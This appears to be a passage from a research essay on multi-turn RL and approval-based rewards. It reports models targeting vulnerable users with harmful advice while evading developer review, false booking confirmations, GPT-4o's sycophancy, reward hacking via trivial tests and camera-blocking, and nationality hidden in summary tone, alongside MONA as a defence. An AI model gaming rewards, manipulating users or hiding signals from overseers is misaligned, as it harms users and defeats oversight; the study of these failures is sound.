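The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

In the therapy setting, the team then made most users reward good advice and only a few reward bad advice. Even when those few were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background details. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer who read a random sample of conversations would see very little wrong.

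Two safeguards had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the total. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, this stopped the model from lying but led it to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to catch than a false confirmation. One such reply asked whether the user was sure about going to New York in that weather.

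Standard tests often missed the problem. The trained models frequently scored no worse than the original model on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). With 2% of users open to manipulation, the scores did not differ at all. Adding safety data improved some models' scores on these tests, but those models still gave harmful advice in the therapy setting.

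Results from newer models also suggest that one test isn't enough to measure how manipulative a model is. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) put six frontier models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings and ranked them in each setting by how often they manipulated. The rankings were almost unrelated across settings, with an average correlation of 0.055. Instructions and incentives mattered most where models could gain by misrepresenting what they would do next, while task difficulty mattered most where they could gain by misrepresenting a fact. The study varied the incentives within each scenario, not the training, so it can't show whether multi-turn training makes models more manipulative.

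Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and chose settings in which they expected problems. They call the advice setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it. Still, the 2% result means that the danger can be real even if most people are unlike the simulated users.

The experiments provide much less evidence about long horizons. Two of the four settings last a single turn, so there is no later rating to influence, and in the booking setting a lie is rewarded immediately. Only the advice setting lets the model get a higher rating later by changing what the user does. The team also tried horizons of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two. But training was unstable at that length, so a better algorithm might produce a different result.

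### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that uses several reward signals to score each response to a prompt, and mentions no score for a whole conversation. The model update it discusses added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

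So approval can contribute to harm without any multi-turn objective. The episode doesn't show that approval alone would have caused the harm, because OpenAI combined several changes and called its analysis an early assessment.

OpenAI's review before release had a related weakness, because its small user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to pass. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in the trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy.

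*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that another production team had a similar problem. The team's models for predicting a thumbs up agreed well with its ordinary reward model about which chatbot was better, but were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. As with the hearts on Meta's chatbot, users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, and often didn't give one to clarifying questions. The predictor therefore scored long replies higher than questions. The team now uses these predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

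A longer horizon could partly correct the bias against questions, but it does nothing to stop people from approving of flattery.

### Approval and horizon are separate causes

Using approval as the score is a separate choice from the horizon, which determines which replies get credit for that score. In the booking example, a developer could replace the user's rating with a check that the booking exists, and a false confirmation would then get no reward at any horizon. If the developer instead kept the user's rating and shortened the horizon to one reply, the false confirmation would still be rewarded.

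A developer could measure the two effects by training four copies of a model with the same simulated users. Two copies would learn from the users' approval and two from an independent check of the result. In each pair, one copy would be rewarded for single replies and the other for everything that followed. Williams and colleagues didn't make this comparison. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on flattery, where the evidence that RLHF makes it worse is mostly observational and doesn't cleanly separate the causes.

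Long horizons cause trouble even when there is no user to please. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A judge model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. Each test was correct, so neither step looked terrible alone, but together they earned a high score for a useless program.

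### Training one step at a time with an overseer who looks ahead

Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). At each step, training maximises only:

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training does not credit earlier steps with rewards from later ones, so the model gains nothing by acting now to raise a later score unless the overseer can see why that action is useful. For the trip planner, the overseer would rate the budget question on whether it is likely to lead to a better trip, without waiting for the user's answer.

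In the programming experiment, MONA used the same scores as ordinary reinforcement learning but didn't reward the model's test-writing for how well its code later scored. The model wrote more varied tests, and its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The measured reward was lower because the model no longer made its own tests easy.

A second experiment took place on a small grid, where a program earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, and the designers want exactly one box. A program that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the data that Google DeepMind released:

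| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated by blocking the camera | 91.5% | 0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

The approval in this test came from a program that contained the intended solution, so the overseer's foresight was perfect. Heath replaced it with approval that a model had learned from examples. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the result mostly reflects too little training. It doesn't show whether an imperfect overseer can prevent cheating and still teach the task.

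### What MONA gives up

A model trained with MONA can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game, so an overseer would probably have given it a low rating.

The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that there is no loss if the overseer has perfect foresight. If the overseer's approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next step onwards, the trained model does at least as well as that expert.

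The teaching experiment by Shani and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much performance an approach like MONA might lose in dialogue. In it, a single-turn teacher was trained on Gemini's predictions of where each reply would lead, which resemble MONA's approval. This teacher did slightly worse than multi-turn RLHF with the smaller models and clearly worse with the larger ones.

The cheating can return if a developer tries to reduce this drawback by letting the overseer see what actually happens next. In a third experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from its own summary. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A matching decision scored +1 and a miss scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality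 was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat that limit by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA stayed near 0.4. When the team then based the approval on the decisions that a frozen model made after reading each summary, the hidden signal returned because summaries that carried it led to better scores.

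CollabLLM's rewards have the same weakness because they come from simulating what follows a reply. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing approval from most to least safe. Letting the AI play out the remaining steps in a simulator comes fifth, just ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning. Judging a single reply by its simulated consequences can therefore preserve much of the incentive to influence the user, at least in ways that work on the simulator.

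Looking at consequences could reduce flattery within a single reply, which MONA can't remove because an overseer who likes agreement will approve of it at every step. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery by showing overseers a simulated outcome before they rate a reply. MONA also still rewards a model for making the overseer believe that a reply will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues think other methods should deal with problems within single replies. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they expected developers to be able to detect and fix.

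### Harm that builds up over a long chat

A supporter of multi-turn training can reply that judging models over short periods is part of the problem. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for people's well-being, argues that labels from a single session favour agreement and validation over longer-term outcomes. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that existing training doesn't penalise long-term changes for the worse in what users want. Neither paper measures these effects, but Anthropic has data on the kind of conversation they describe.

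Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automatic classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Typically, the user wanted something confirmed, such as a theory of persecution. Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the answer.

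Most of the chats with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs got worse as they went on, so a judge who compares two replies at one turn might see only a little extra encouragement. The other two kinds of risk usually stayed at about the same level throughout. This gives a judge a better chance of spotting them in a single exchange.

Scoring the whole conversation might also miss the escalation. In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated interactions, all three kinds of risky conversation got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, and those chats often contained signs of regret. As with the hotel booking, the rating reflects the harm only if the user notices it before rating.

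Each rating covers a whole conversation, so multi-turn training on these ratings could reinforce the replies that led the user to a false belief. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful assistant, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

Anthropic's team also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations, chosen because they tended to draw out the harmful behaviour. Picking the replies that the reward model scored highest didn't change the share of harmful replies much. This suggests that scoring single replies doesn't have to encourage this harm, as raw approval might, but an ordinary reward model didn't prevent it on these examples.

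*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update (29 April 2025), attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A measure of long-term satisfaction would penalise advice that people come to regret. But someone who, like Bob, has come to believe a conspiracy theory may stay satisfied for months, and the measure would then reward the replies that persuaded him.

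A reader who hasn't taken part in the chat should be harder to win over. With MONA, that reader could give a low rating to the first reply that confirms the theory, without waiting for the user to regret anything. But the reader would have to recognise the danger at that turn, when the reply may still look like ordinary encouragement.
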